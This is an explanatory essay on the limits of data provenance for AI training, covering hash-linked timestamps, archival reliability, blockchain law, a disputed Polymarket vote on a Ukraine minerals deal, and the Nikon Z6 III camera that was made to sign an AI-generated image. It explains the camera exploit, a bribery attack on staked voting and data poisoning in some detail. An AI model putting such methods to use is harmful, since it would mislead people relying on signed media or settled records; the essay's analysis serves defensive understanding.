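# Why recording data permanently does not make it true for AI training

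## What a permanent record proves and what it leaves open

Data provenance is the history of a piece of data, including who or what made it, when, and what has happened to it since. It matters for AI because developers train models on very large collections of text, images and measurements, most of them made by other people, and anyone relying on a model has reason to ask what went into it. Cryptography can help verify part of this history. A hash lets a person check whether a file has changed, and a digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key. A blockchain is a log that many computers keep jointly. It preserves the order in which people added entries and is built so that nobody can quietly alter old ones.

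Some advocates of these tools promise more than that. In *How to build trust in AI with blockchain technology*, an article on IBM's website, Karen Kilroy proposes blockchain as a "trail of truth" for the data in AI systems. Kilroy runs a company that sells such a service, so the phrase is a vendor's, not IBM's. She worried that someone might hack the dataset behind Riley, a phone app that describes their surroundings to blind people, and a ledger does help against that. IBM's own *What is blockchain and artificial intelligence (AI)?* makes the milder promise that a blockchain record of where data came from helps improve trust in the data's integrity and in the AI's recommendations. Prove AI, another vendor, goes furthest, telling customers that tamper resistance lets their partners verify the "quality and factuality" of training data.

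This section tests the claim that storing training data on an unchangeable ledger makes the resulting AI trustworthy. Even people in the blockchain business acknowledge that a ledger doesn't correct bad input. Chainlink is a company that supplies blockchains with outside data, which they cannot check for themselves (engineers call this the oracle problem). Its page *Data Integrity in Blockchain* acknowledges that if the input is flawed, immutability "simply locks in an error", though a notice on the page says a language model wrote it or substantially helped to. *Why Build a Blockchain Truth Machine for AI?*, an O'Reilly book chapter that advocates a tamper-evident ledger in every part of an AI system, also accepts the rule of garbage in, garbage out. Following one bad sentence through such a system shows where the ledger's guarantee ends.

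### One false sentence, four checks

A writer, Ana, types "Sydney is the capital of Australia" into a file. (The capital is Canberra.) The file ends up in a training set, and years later a checker wants to know how much to trust the file.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters, and changing a single letter of Ana's sentence gives a very different string. Different files with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone can make. The checker hashes the file and gets the same hash that Ana published, so the checker knows that the file holds the same bits as the one Ana hashed.

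For a digital signature, Ana keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. She uses the secret key and the hash to compute a code that nobody else can produce but anybody can check with the public key. If the code passes, the checker knows that someone with Ana's secret key signed exactly this sentence. That person was Ana, as long as the key is hers and nobody has stolen it. Content Credentials, the signed labels that some cameras attach to photographs, use the same method.

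Ana could have set her own clock to any date, so she sends the hash to a trusted time-stamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. If the service is honest, the checker now knows that the sentence existed by that date, though it may be much older. The service received only the hash, so its stamp is not evidence that the sentence is true.

A dishonest service could still give Ana a false date. An append-only ledger makes that much harder because each new entry contains a hash of the one before. Anyone who changes an old entry must redo all the later ones, and the result would no longer match the copies other people hold. The checker now knows that Ana's entry has kept its place in the sequence, unaltered, since the day it was added. Her claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is still false, even though the entry passed every check.

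### What the inventors of the linked timestamp set out to prove

The chain of hashes comes from Haber and Stornetta (1991), two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, they wanted a method that would reveal a change to even one bit of a document and prevent anyone from stamping it with a false date, even if the time-stamping service colluded in the fraud. These guarantees are narrower than the power that the paper's opening stanza, from Shakespeare, credits to time, "To unmask falsehood, and bring truth to light".

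In their scheme the service answers the nth request with a signed certificate

C_n = (n, t_n, ID_n, y_n; L_n),

where t_n is the time, ID_n identifies the client, y_n is the hash of the client's document, and L_n carries the link to the previous request:

L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

H is a hash function, so each link contains a fingerprint of the link before it. The service cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would need bits from requests that nobody has sent yet. It cannot backdate one either, because other clients already hold the certificates that should mention it. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a false chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

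They also give a version with no central service, in which the document's hash picks k clients at random and each of them signs the date. If a fraction ε of clients would lie, a forger needs about (1/ε)^k attempts to draw a panel made up only of liars. Even if nine in ten clients would lie, a forger facing a panel of 500 would need nearly 10^23 attempts. This makes the date very hard to forge, but it doesn't show whether the document's contents are true.

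Haber and Stornetta advise that where time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp should be treated only as evidence that nobody has back-dated the document. They also conjecture, without proof, that no purely algorithmic scheme can add more credibility to a document than time-stamping does. The inventors of the technique therefore claimed much less for it than the phrase "trail of truth" implies.

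In one kind of case, a timestamp is evidence of more than a date. If a company routinely stamps all its documents every day and some turn out years later to be incriminating, by the time anyone knows which ones to doctor, it is too late to change the stamped copies undetected. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". The same reasoning applies to training data. If someone stamped a web page in 2015, nobody can have rewritten that copy in 2026 to suit a dispute of that year. The stamp therefore rules out lies added later, but it doesn't show whether the page was accurate in 2015.

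Permanence also has limits. If someone breaks the hash function, every timestamp that relied on it comes into doubt, unless its owner had already renewed it under a stronger function. And a ledger often holds only a file's hash, so someone else has to keep the file itself.

### Integrity, authenticity, honesty and truth

Much of the overselling depends on the word "integrity". Chainlink defines it to include accuracy. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) extends it well beyond the prevention of tampering, to verifiable chains of trust between an AI system's inputs, processing and outputs. These are reasonable goals, but a hash provides integrity only in the narrow sense that the data are the same bits as at some earlier moment. It does not establish authenticity, which means that the data come from their stated source; honesty, which means that the speaker asserts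 only what she believes; or truth, which depends on how things are in the world.

Ana's sentence shows that a record can have some of the four properties without the others. If she believes that Sydney is the capital, the file has integrity, authenticity and an honest author, but it is false. If she knows better and wants to mislead, every cryptographic check gives the same result. If a stranger forges a note in her name that gives Canberra as the capital, the note is inauthentic but true. If an intruder breaks into the archive and changes "Sydney" to "Canberra", the file becomes correct, but its hash no longer matches and the alarm goes off. An attacker who plants false documents before anyone computes a hash, which is one form of data poisoning, sets off no alarm.

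Archivists distinguished a record's authenticity from its reliability long before blockchains, though people tend to confuse the two. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Luciana Duranti calls a record authentic when it is the document it claims to be. It is reliable when a reader can treat it as standing for the fact it reports, as a good certificate of citizenship stands for the fact that someone is a citizen. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how much control there was over the procedure for making it. Proving afterwards that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable. Duranti writes that an electronic message nobody controlled at its creation does not become reliable when someone seals or time-stamps it. Likewise, a personal seal and safe storage would have secured a medieval charter's authenticity but not its reliability.

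Duranti counts a signature among the elements that make a record complete, because it makes a named person responsible for the content and so gives that person some reason to get it right. But she says readers also need to know that someone competent made the record, soon after the events, in the regular course of work, and with a duty to be accurate or a direct interest in accuracy. A typical forum post in a training set meets few of those conditions, and hashing the post does not make it meet any more of them.

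In *Trusting records* (2016), the archival scholar Victoria Lemieux examined a proposed land registry for a developing country. She concluded that a blockchain could protect the integrity of records, at least in the near term and with proper security, but did not guarantee that the information was reliable in the first place. In *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems* (2017), she noted that clerks usually create records in an ordinary database and the blockchain receives a hash afterwards, so mistaken or unauthorised entries go onto the chain along with the good ones. Where smart contracts (programs that run on the ledger) create the records themselves, she thought at the time that accuracy was more likely to fall than to improve. Mistakes are also awkward to fix. A clerk who misspells an owner's name can add a corrected entry, but the record of a car loan secured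 on the house may still point to the hash of the misspelt one.

### Where the law draws the line

The Vermont General Assembly's *Blockchain enabling*, section 1913 of title 12 of the state's statutes, sets out what a court should presume about a blockchain entry. A record verified through a valid application of blockchain technology is presumed authentic. The court also presumes that the record was added on the date shown on the chain, by the person the chain identifies. Under subsection (b)(4), no presumption extends to the "truthfulness, validity, or legal status" of the contents. An opponent who disputes the record's authenticity must produce evidence, but the presumption does not place on anyone the burden of persuading the court that what the record describes is accurate.

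Under the Vermont statute, if a qualified person swears that a blockchain record was part of a regular business practice, the court treats it as a business record and accepts it as evidence of what it reports, unless the source or method of preparation appears untrustworthy. This kind of trustworthiness is close to what Duranti calls reliability, and the blockchain does not provide it. In 2017, Lemieux described the Vermont law as turning blockchain records into legally recognised facts, which is broader than the text now in force.

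The European Union's rules on electronic seals and ledgers have much the same limit. Under the regulation on electronic trust services, published on EUR-Lex, a qualified electronic seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) lists the requirements for the EU's highest ledger status, which do not include the accuracy of the records. The ledger must have a qualified provider, establish where records came from, keep them in order and make any later change detectable.

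### What certainty about the source is worth

Suppose a source is right in 90% of its statements on some subject, and a reader has nothing else to go on. If the reader knows for certain that the source made a particular statement, the reader should be about 90% confident that it is true. Recording the statement permanently on a ledger does not change that figure, because it has no effect on how reliable the source was. The figure is still 90% after ten years, and after ten thousand computers have copied the entry, because copying a statement does not check whether it is true.

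Provenance helps when the origin of a statement is in doubt. Suppose the source is right 90% of the time, forged statements are true half the time, and q is the probability that the statement really comes from the source, unaltered. The reader's confidence that the statement is true is then 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 82% at q = 0.8. A valid signature that raises q to 1 raises this confidence to 90%, but raising it further takes more evidence about the world. On a yes-or-no question where both answers began equally likely, agreement from a second source that is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would raise it to nearly 99%.

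A language model generates text using a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model gives higher probability to the text in its data. The adjustment works on the text itself, so Ana's sentence makes the model more likely to name Sydney as the capital whether or not a ledger holds the sentence's hash. A developer can prevent this by removing the sentence before training, and enough other text naming Canberra can outweigh it.

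## A disputed blockchain vote on a Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 a blockchain recorded that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not signed a deal. The entry settled a bet on Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcomes of real events. No hash failed and nobody altered an old entry. The error was in the information supplied to the ledger, which relies on people to report what happens in the outside world.

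Polymarket traders bet on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" A Yes share would pay one dollar if the answer was Yes and nothing if it was No, so traders read its price as a probability. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), that price rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the market had about $7 million in bets. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reported that a deal was in the works but "nothing has been signed". Washington and Kyiv signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, a month after the bet's deadline.

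### How the answer became Yes

Polymarket relied on UMA (Universal Market Access) to decide the outcome. In this system, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody objects within a set period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives as two hours to two days. An objector puts down an equal bond, and if the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's tokens vote on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, or locked up as a deposit. Voters submit sealed votes and later reveal them, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake.

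Token holders can also answer that a question is too early to settle. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 53.93% ended in "too early". That was also the right answer to the minerals question, which had about a week to go and no agreement, but the token holders voted Yes.

Reports differ on how concentrated the votes were. CoinDesk named one wallet, BornTooLate.Eth, which had staked about 1.3 million tokens and ranked among UMA's five largest stakers. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quoted a security researcher, Vladimir S., who said that one "tycoon" had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. On that count, 1.3 million tokens would be 6.5% of the total. Liu and colleagues put UMA's threshold at 65%. If that threshold applied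 in March 2025, a holder with a quarter of the votes still needed more than half of everyone else's.

Holders of Yes shares collected one dollar per share. The largest individual gain was about $55,000 and the largest loss was about $73,000. Polymarket refused to give refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". But its spokesperson admitted on the chat service Discord that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification".

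UMA's supporters replied that there had been no attack and that the oracle had worked as intended. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025), an aggregator's report that leads with the accusation, also gives a milder explanation, that the voters were negligent and Polymarket published its clarification only after they had committed their votes. CoinDesk changed its headline a day after publication to use the neutral word "clash", but the text still described an attack.

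The sums involved are somewhat more consistent with negligence than with a planned theft. CoinDesk's report estimated that 1.3 million tokens would have cost over $2 million, and the wallet had started buying more than a year earlier, yet no account made more than about $55,000 on the market. The comparison isn't conclusive, because voting doesn't use up tokens and one person can spread bets over several accounts. But the complaint that the answer was wrong doesn't depend on the motive.

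### Later rules and larger disputes

Nechepurenko (2026) describes in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* how UMA's newer software can restrict who may propose an answer. This should reduce premature proposals like the one in the minerals market, but the token vote remains the last resort for disputed proposals. In October 2026, Polymarket was testing a rebuilt platform with "modular oracles", according to Smith (2026) in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*.

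Much larger disputes followed. A market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025 drew $242 million, and its outcome flipped from Yes to No after repeated challenges, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. In June 2026 traders fought over whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported that it had, but that it disclosed the sale a day after the deadline. The same month, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because people disagreed about the word "permanent", according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported a lawsuit in July alleging that Polymarket's way of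 establishing the truth can be manipulated.

These cases depend largely on what words mean. As Liu and colleagues point out, if a question has no single right answer, there is no correct vote to compare the result with. The minerals market was far smaller but is a cleaner test, because its question had a right answer and the vote produced a wrong one.

Such disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket and 1,604 challenges, about 1%. Most of the other 99% are probably right, but the count shows only that nobody posted a bond to challenge them. Nechepurenko defines an answer as final once the ordinary challenge process can no longer change it, and adds that calling an answer final is not a claim that it is true.

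### What an oracle can guarantee

An oracle is any device, service or vote that supplies a blockchain with information about the outside world. Here, the oracle problem is that the computers that keep the ledger can verify that a token holder cast a vote, because the vote is recorded there, but not whether the vote matches what happened in the negotiations between Washington and Kyiv.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3, explains that an oracle can ensure that a program fetched the weather in New York from a particular website, but can't ensure that the website reports the weather correctly. The survey adds that a source's trustworthiness is often a good proxy for that of its data.

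Even proving what a website sent is hard. A browser and a website share the secret key that protects their traffic, and the website does not sign what it sends, so a user could forge a saved page with that key. One system, Town Crier, has a program inside protected hardware fetch the page and certify its contents. Another, DECO, splits the key between the user and the oracle while the connection is open, so that the user can't forge anything alone. In a simpler version of DECO, the traffic passes through the oracle, but an attacker who diverts network routes can defeat it. If the hardware or the protocol is secure, the proof shows what the website sent, but the answer is true only if the website is also right.

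Polymarket settled bets on the war in Ukraine using a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that on 15 November 2025 someone edited the map to show a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened. A bet was settled using the edited map, and the advance then disappeared from it. A perfect proof of what the website displayed would have authenticated the false map.

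### Seven reporters and one wrong page

The usual protection against a single bad source is to ask several reporters and take the median, the middle value when their answers are in order. Suppose seven reporters supply the noon temperature in Kyiv. Four answer honestly with 20, 20, 21 and 21 degrees, and three lie and answer 90. The median is 21, and it would still be 21 if the liars had answered a million. As long as no more than three of the seven lie, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest answers, but if a fourth also answered 90, the median would be 90.

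Allen and colleagues note that designers often assume fewer than a third of the reporters are malicious. That is stricter than the median requires, because the reporters' computers must also agree on which answers to count. It is also hard to be sure that seven accounts belong to seven people.

If all seven are honest but look up the temperature on the same weather page, and that page mistakenly shows 12 degrees, then every report will be 12, and so will the median.

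If seven reporters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single reporter. A median therefore gives a true answer, to within the honest reporters' own errors, when most reporters are honest and most of the honest ones have not made the same mistake, but counting the reporters doesn't show that either condition holds.

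### Paying voters to agree

A staked vote is useful for questions that no data feed covers, such as whether two governments have reached an agreement. Voters need a reason to do the work honestly, but the system has no independent record of the right answer, so it can pay them for agreeing with the result but not for being right.

Suppose 101 voters each have one vote. A voter gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting against it. The true answer is No.

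| A voter's choice | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | +$10 | −$10 |
| Yes | −$10 | +$10 |

A voter earns the most by voting No if they expect the others to tell the truth, and by voting Yes if they expect the others to say Yes. Telling the truth and agreeing on the falsehood are therefore both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. The payments in the table are the same in both cases and don't depend on what happened in Ukraine.

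Voters who can't consult each other will probably expect the others to look at the facts, because the facts are the obvious thing to agree on. This favors the true answer, but a bribe can remove that advantage at little or no cost. Suppose a briber promises $21 to everyone who votes Yes, payable only if No wins. A Yes voter now gets $11 if No wins (the $21 less the $10 penalty) and the usual $10 if Yes wins. A No voter gets $10 if No wins and loses $10 if Yes wins. Yes pays better either way, so all 101 voters choose it, Yes wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber only has to make the promise believable, which requires at most $1,050 in backing, because No wins only if 50 or fewer people vote Yes. Designers of these systems call this the P + epsilon attack.

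A large holder can have a similar effect without paying anyone or controlling a majority, by having enough votes to change what the others expect. If one person controls 25 of the 101 votes and will vote Yes, then Yes needs only 26 of the other 76. Each small voter is trying to predict the winning side, so they should vote Yes once a Yes majority seems more likely than not.

Unlike this game, UMA has a 65% threshold, which makes it harder for a minority to carry the result, and sealed votes, which hide what a large holder has done until it is too late to copy. But voters can still talk to each other. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) described anonymous traders "thrashing it out in an online chatroom". The game shows only that fear of losing their stakes could have given voters in the minerals market a reason to follow a large holder, even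 if they had no bet on the market and took no bribe. Nobody has shown that voters did so for that reason.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues assume that checking the facts also costs each voter $1, or about five minutes of work at $12 an hour. In the example, a voter who checks and votes with the majority earns $9, while one who guesses the majority correctly without checking earns $10.

UMA's main defence against manipulation is the risk to its token's value, which lies outside the voting game itself. During a later dispute, in June 2025, its chief executive Hart Lambur told DL News that in a manipulated system "the UMA token becomes worthless", so token holders have every reason to be careful. This risk does deter manipulation, but Liu and colleagues object that the loss has no fixed relation to what someone could gain from a particular market. In their design, the stake that a manipulator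 would lose must be at least as large as the possible gain. With a 65% threshold, a market on which someone could make $6.5 million needs at least $10 million in stakes behind it. When they compared past disputes with UMA's stakes, they found 24 markets where the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote.

They propose to let anyone who thinks a vote was wrong appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who voted falsely. In their simulation, with a $1 cost of checking, rewards of about $120 would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets that the system could safely accept. The possibility of review gives voters a reason to consider the facts as well as how others will vote. The answer is then true if the reviewer is competent and honest, so the system relies on the kind of trust that blockchain enthusiasts had hoped to avoid.

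Economists have studied the more general problem of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check, which they call peer prediction. The basic method uses one person's report to forecast what another person will report, and pays the first person according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose 80% of diners like a restaurant and one diner has a bad meal. If she is paid to match the majority, she should still say it was good. Under peer prediction, a report of "bad" might produce a forecast that the next diner has perhaps a 60% chance of saying "good". If she really expects that after her bad meal, and the next diner is honest, she can expect to earn the most by telling the truth.

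Peer prediction requires the designer to know roughly how one person's experience bears on another's, and everyone saying "good" is still an equilibrium, whatever they experienced. Some later versions pay at least as much for honesty as for empty agreement, but they need people to answer many similar questions, and a minerals treaty is a one-off. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock applied peer prediction to market settlement in 2017. Their mechanism, as Liu and colleagues note, gives a fractional outcome, but today's markets need a yes or a no. At best, peer prediction gets people to report what they believe, so if they have all read the same false article, it pays them for repeating it.

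### Whether AI can do the checking

Language models can read the news faster than token holders and have no tokens to protect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, Caldarelli (2025) argues that AI can improve oracles without solving the problem. It can help choose reliable sources, extract facts from text and flag reports that look abnormal. But a model also depends on its inputs, so oracles would still rely on outside information that nobody on the chain can verify. Caldarelli therefore calls the problem "epistemological", a matter of how anyone could know, and adds that models sometimes invent facts, answer the same question differently on different days or can be misled by inputs designed to fool them. This is a position paper based on existing literature, with no new measurements.

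A system that compared the Myrnohrad map with other reports from the front might have flagged an advance that no other source had reported. But a real surprise attack would look just as odd in its first hours. Caldarelli likewise notes, in discussing price feeds that smooth out sudden jumps, that an outlier is not necessarily wrong.

The minerals market fits Caldarelli's argument less well. The inputs were accurate, since news outlets correctly reported no agreement, and a model that read those reports and had the power to settle the bet would probably have got it right. The failure was in the vote, which could override the evidence. Caldarelli's argument also applies to judges and journalists, who depend on what other people tell them. It shows that a model can't be infallible, but not whether a model would make fewer mistakes than UMA's voters.

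Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, come closest to measuring that. They asked five language models with web search to settle each of 259 disputed and later resolved Polymarket questions three times, using only information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 232 of them, or 89.58%, and the weakest on 71.43%. The models were much worse at predicting from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise. The best got 57% right, where guessing would get 50%.

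The high agreement suggests that models can do much of the interpretive work. It doesn't show how often they were right, because Wen and colleagues used UMA's decision as the correct answer. A model that answered No to the minerals question would have lost a point. The 27 disagreements could be the model's mistakes, UMA's mistakes or questions with no clear answer, but the score counts them all against the model. The time limit was also only an instruction in the prompt, so the model may have used later news. A better test would have independent judges decide the cases without seeing either answer.

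*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes having models settle the routine cases and people decide the ambiguous ones. That could work well, but it would not have helped in March 2025 if the same token holders had still decided the disputed case.

### What a model would learn from the settled market

Suppose a developer trains a forecasting model on Polymarket questions and their recorded outcomes. One training example pairs the minerals deal question with the answer Yes. The developer can confirm that this example matches the blockchain exactly.

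Forecasts are commonly scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the recorded answer, and lower scores are better. The recorded answer here was Yes, so a model that gave Yes a 9% probability on 24 March, as the traders did, scores 2.41, while a model that gave it 91% scores 0.09. With the correct label, these scores would be swapped. Because training moves a model towards better scores, training on this record would move it towards the wrong answer.

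One bad label among more than a hundred thousand would hardly matter. It matters more that every label for a disputed market records how UMA's token holders voted, so the model improves its score by learning to predict their votes, including any habit of following a large holder. When the vote matches the event, predicting either gives the same score, so the developer might not notice that the model had learned to predict votes until a question like the minerals deal came up.

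## The Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image

The minerals market went wrong because the ledger depended on people to report what had happened. Camera makers have tried to remove that dependence by building cameras that sign each picture as they take it. In September 2025 a photographer showed that one of these cameras, the Nikon Z6 III, could be made to sign an AI-generated picture. He did not break the signature or the hash, and the picture passed an online check.

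### How a camera's credential works

The Z6 III uses Content Credentials, which are signed labels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes the standard for them. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in the group.

Suppose a photographer named Marek takes a picture of a flooded bridge with such a camera. The camera writes several statements about the file, called assertions, such as which camera model took the picture and when. C2PA (2025), in its answers to common criticisms, counts 20 standard kinds of assertion and lets anyone define more. Only two are compulsory. One lists the actions behind the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains a hash of the picture, which binds the statements to that picture only.

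The camera links the assertions in a structure called the claim, which it signs with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which usually travels inside the image file. The key belongs to the camera, not to Marek. The core standard doesn't cover people's identities, so his picture can carry proof that it came from a Nikon without naming him.

A company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to a particular maker or product. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise websites, but C2PA keeps its own list because it wants only approved products to sign pictures.

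When Marek sends the photograph to a newspaper, the picture editor opens it in a validator, a program that checks credentials. The validator hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. The hashes would not match if someone had painted the water into a picture of a dry bridge after the camera signed it. The validator also checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. A fake signed with a homemade certificate would fail because the certificate would not trace back to one of those authorities.

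If Marek crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient". The software also checks the original when Marek adds it and stores the result, because the newspaper doesn't have the uncropped original and can't check its hash. If he crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the history doesn't record the crop, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for it.

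Certificates also expire, and an authority can revoke one early if a thief steals the key or the product turns out to be unsafe. A trusted timestamp, like the one Ana got for her sentence about Sydney, can show that a signature dates from before the certificate expired.

C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

### The Z6 III in September 2025

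Nikon released version 2.00 of the camera's firmware, its built-in software, on 27 August 2025. The update added the Nikon Authenticity Service, aimed mainly at media organisations and professional creators. Nikon (2025) told customers that the service would let them prove a photo was taken with a Nikon camera and, if they edited it in compatible software, that "no misleading edits have been made". Photographers had to apply for a certificate through the company's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and load it onto the camera.

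About a week later, Adam Horshack, a photographer known for technical tests of cameras, found a way to misuse the feature. He had two Z6 IIIs, only one of which had a certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he got the certified camera to sign a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" Everything visible in it came from the other camera, but the picture still passed the online check run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard. Horshack pointed out that he had made the camera's cryptography meaningless without defeating it. Nikon described the feature as a beta version, but it was open to the public.

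Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September. By the next day, nine days after the launch, it had suspended the service, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

Later that month, Horshack used Google's Gemini model to generate a picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform looking back from the cockpit of an airliner, with a "Purr Airlines" jet outside the window, and his Z6 III signed it. In his first test, the uncertified camera had photographed words on a screen, but this image was a digital copy of the AI-generated file, exact except for its colours. The signed version had a purple tint, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* quoted him as saying that his own rough colour conversion caused the tint and that better software would remove it.

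Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but it didn't disable the ones already on cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained that a camera could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which would delete the certificate. Nikon therefore emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was the right decision, but honest photographers lost the credentials on every picture they had signed in those weeks.

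Sources disagree about when the revocation took effect. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the standard, gives November 2025. But by 22 September, PetaPixel was reporting that Horshack's pictures failed if he forced a validator to check for revocation. The paper, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a test made "over six months later", which would put the revocation before late October. Both pieces of evidence fit September but not November, so September is almost certainly correct, at least for Horshack's certificate.

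Even then, most people who checked the pug picture would have seen a valid credential, because the common validators didn't look for revocations by default. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change this. Nikon couldn't make that change itself, and Horshack told PetaPixel that the company had done "everything they possibly could".

Nikon promised to announce the service's return on the Imaging Cloud website. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that the company had given no timetable for a fix. Nikon does not appear to have announced the service's return since then, so it is probably still suspended, though a missing announcement is weak evidence.

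### A photographed screen and a false caption

The Nikon camera signed a picture its own sensor had not captured, a fault that better engineering can fix. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse to combine its pictures with unsigned material, and Horshack suggested that it stop signing pictures made with the affected feature. Either change would have prevented the camera from signing the AI-generated image of a pug.

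Neither would stop Marek from displaying an AI-generated flood on a large monitor and photographing the monitor. The camera signs whatever its sensor captures. Every assertion in the manifest is accurate, since this camera did take this picture at this time, but a newspaper reader will think the picture shows a real flood.

A camera that also measured distance could detect that the "flood" was flat. That would catch careless forgeries, though it would also flag honest photographs of posters and paintings. It would not help if Marek hired actors and a water truck and staged a rescue on the bridge, because the scene would have depth and the light would be real.

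Photographing a screen tends to destroy the traces that software uses to detect AI-generated images. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), compares detectors on pictures that have been digitised a second time. One detector, DRCT, was 89.6% accurate overall but only 64.3% accurate on these pictures. Another, DIRE, fell from 79.4% to 1.4%, which is far worse than guessing. An older detector, GramNet, did slightly better on these pictures than overall, so the problem may not be hopeless, but a developer couldn't rely on a typical detector to catch Marek's monitor.

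Someone can also mislead people with a real picture. Suppose Marek photographed a flood in 2021 and someone posts the picture in 2026 with the caption "This morning, after the mayor ignored the warnings". The hash covers the picture but not the caption, which is part of the post. If the manifest includes the original date, a reader who opens it can see that "this morning" is false. But nothing in the manifest shows whether the mayor ignored the warnings. Marek could put a caption in the manifest and have it signed too, but it would be no more reliable than Ana's sentence about Sydney.

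No signature can settle either case, because in both the signed data are exactly what the camera recorded. Jia and colleagues similarly write that a valid manifest can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event in the picture took place.

### What the security analysis found

The photographed screen would be a problem even if every part of the system worked perfectly. Golaszewski and colleagues examined whether the parts do work. Most of the team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member came from the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs the photo-analysis service FotoForensics and has been evaluating the standard since 2021, according to UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). The team reviewed the specifications, several validators and the programme that certifies products. They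 also formally analysed the core protocols, checking mathematically what an attacker could achieve within the rules of the model.

They found that the specifications make only two security claims, and they added three goals that they think any such system needs.

| Goal | What it requires | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators can detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
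| Weak file integrity | Validators can detect changes to the file, except in parts the signer left out | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the time | Golaszewski and colleagues |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same rules and trust lists reach the same verdict | Golaszewski and colleagues |
| Strong file integrity | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file | Golaszewski and colleagues |

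They concluded that the system meets none of the five. The most damaging reason is that the specifications make it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, which is also why the pug picture stayed valid. A validator can follow every rule and still accept a signature made with a key known to be compromised. When the team tested Horshack's picture, Adobe's Inspect tool showed the signature as valid and another approved validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

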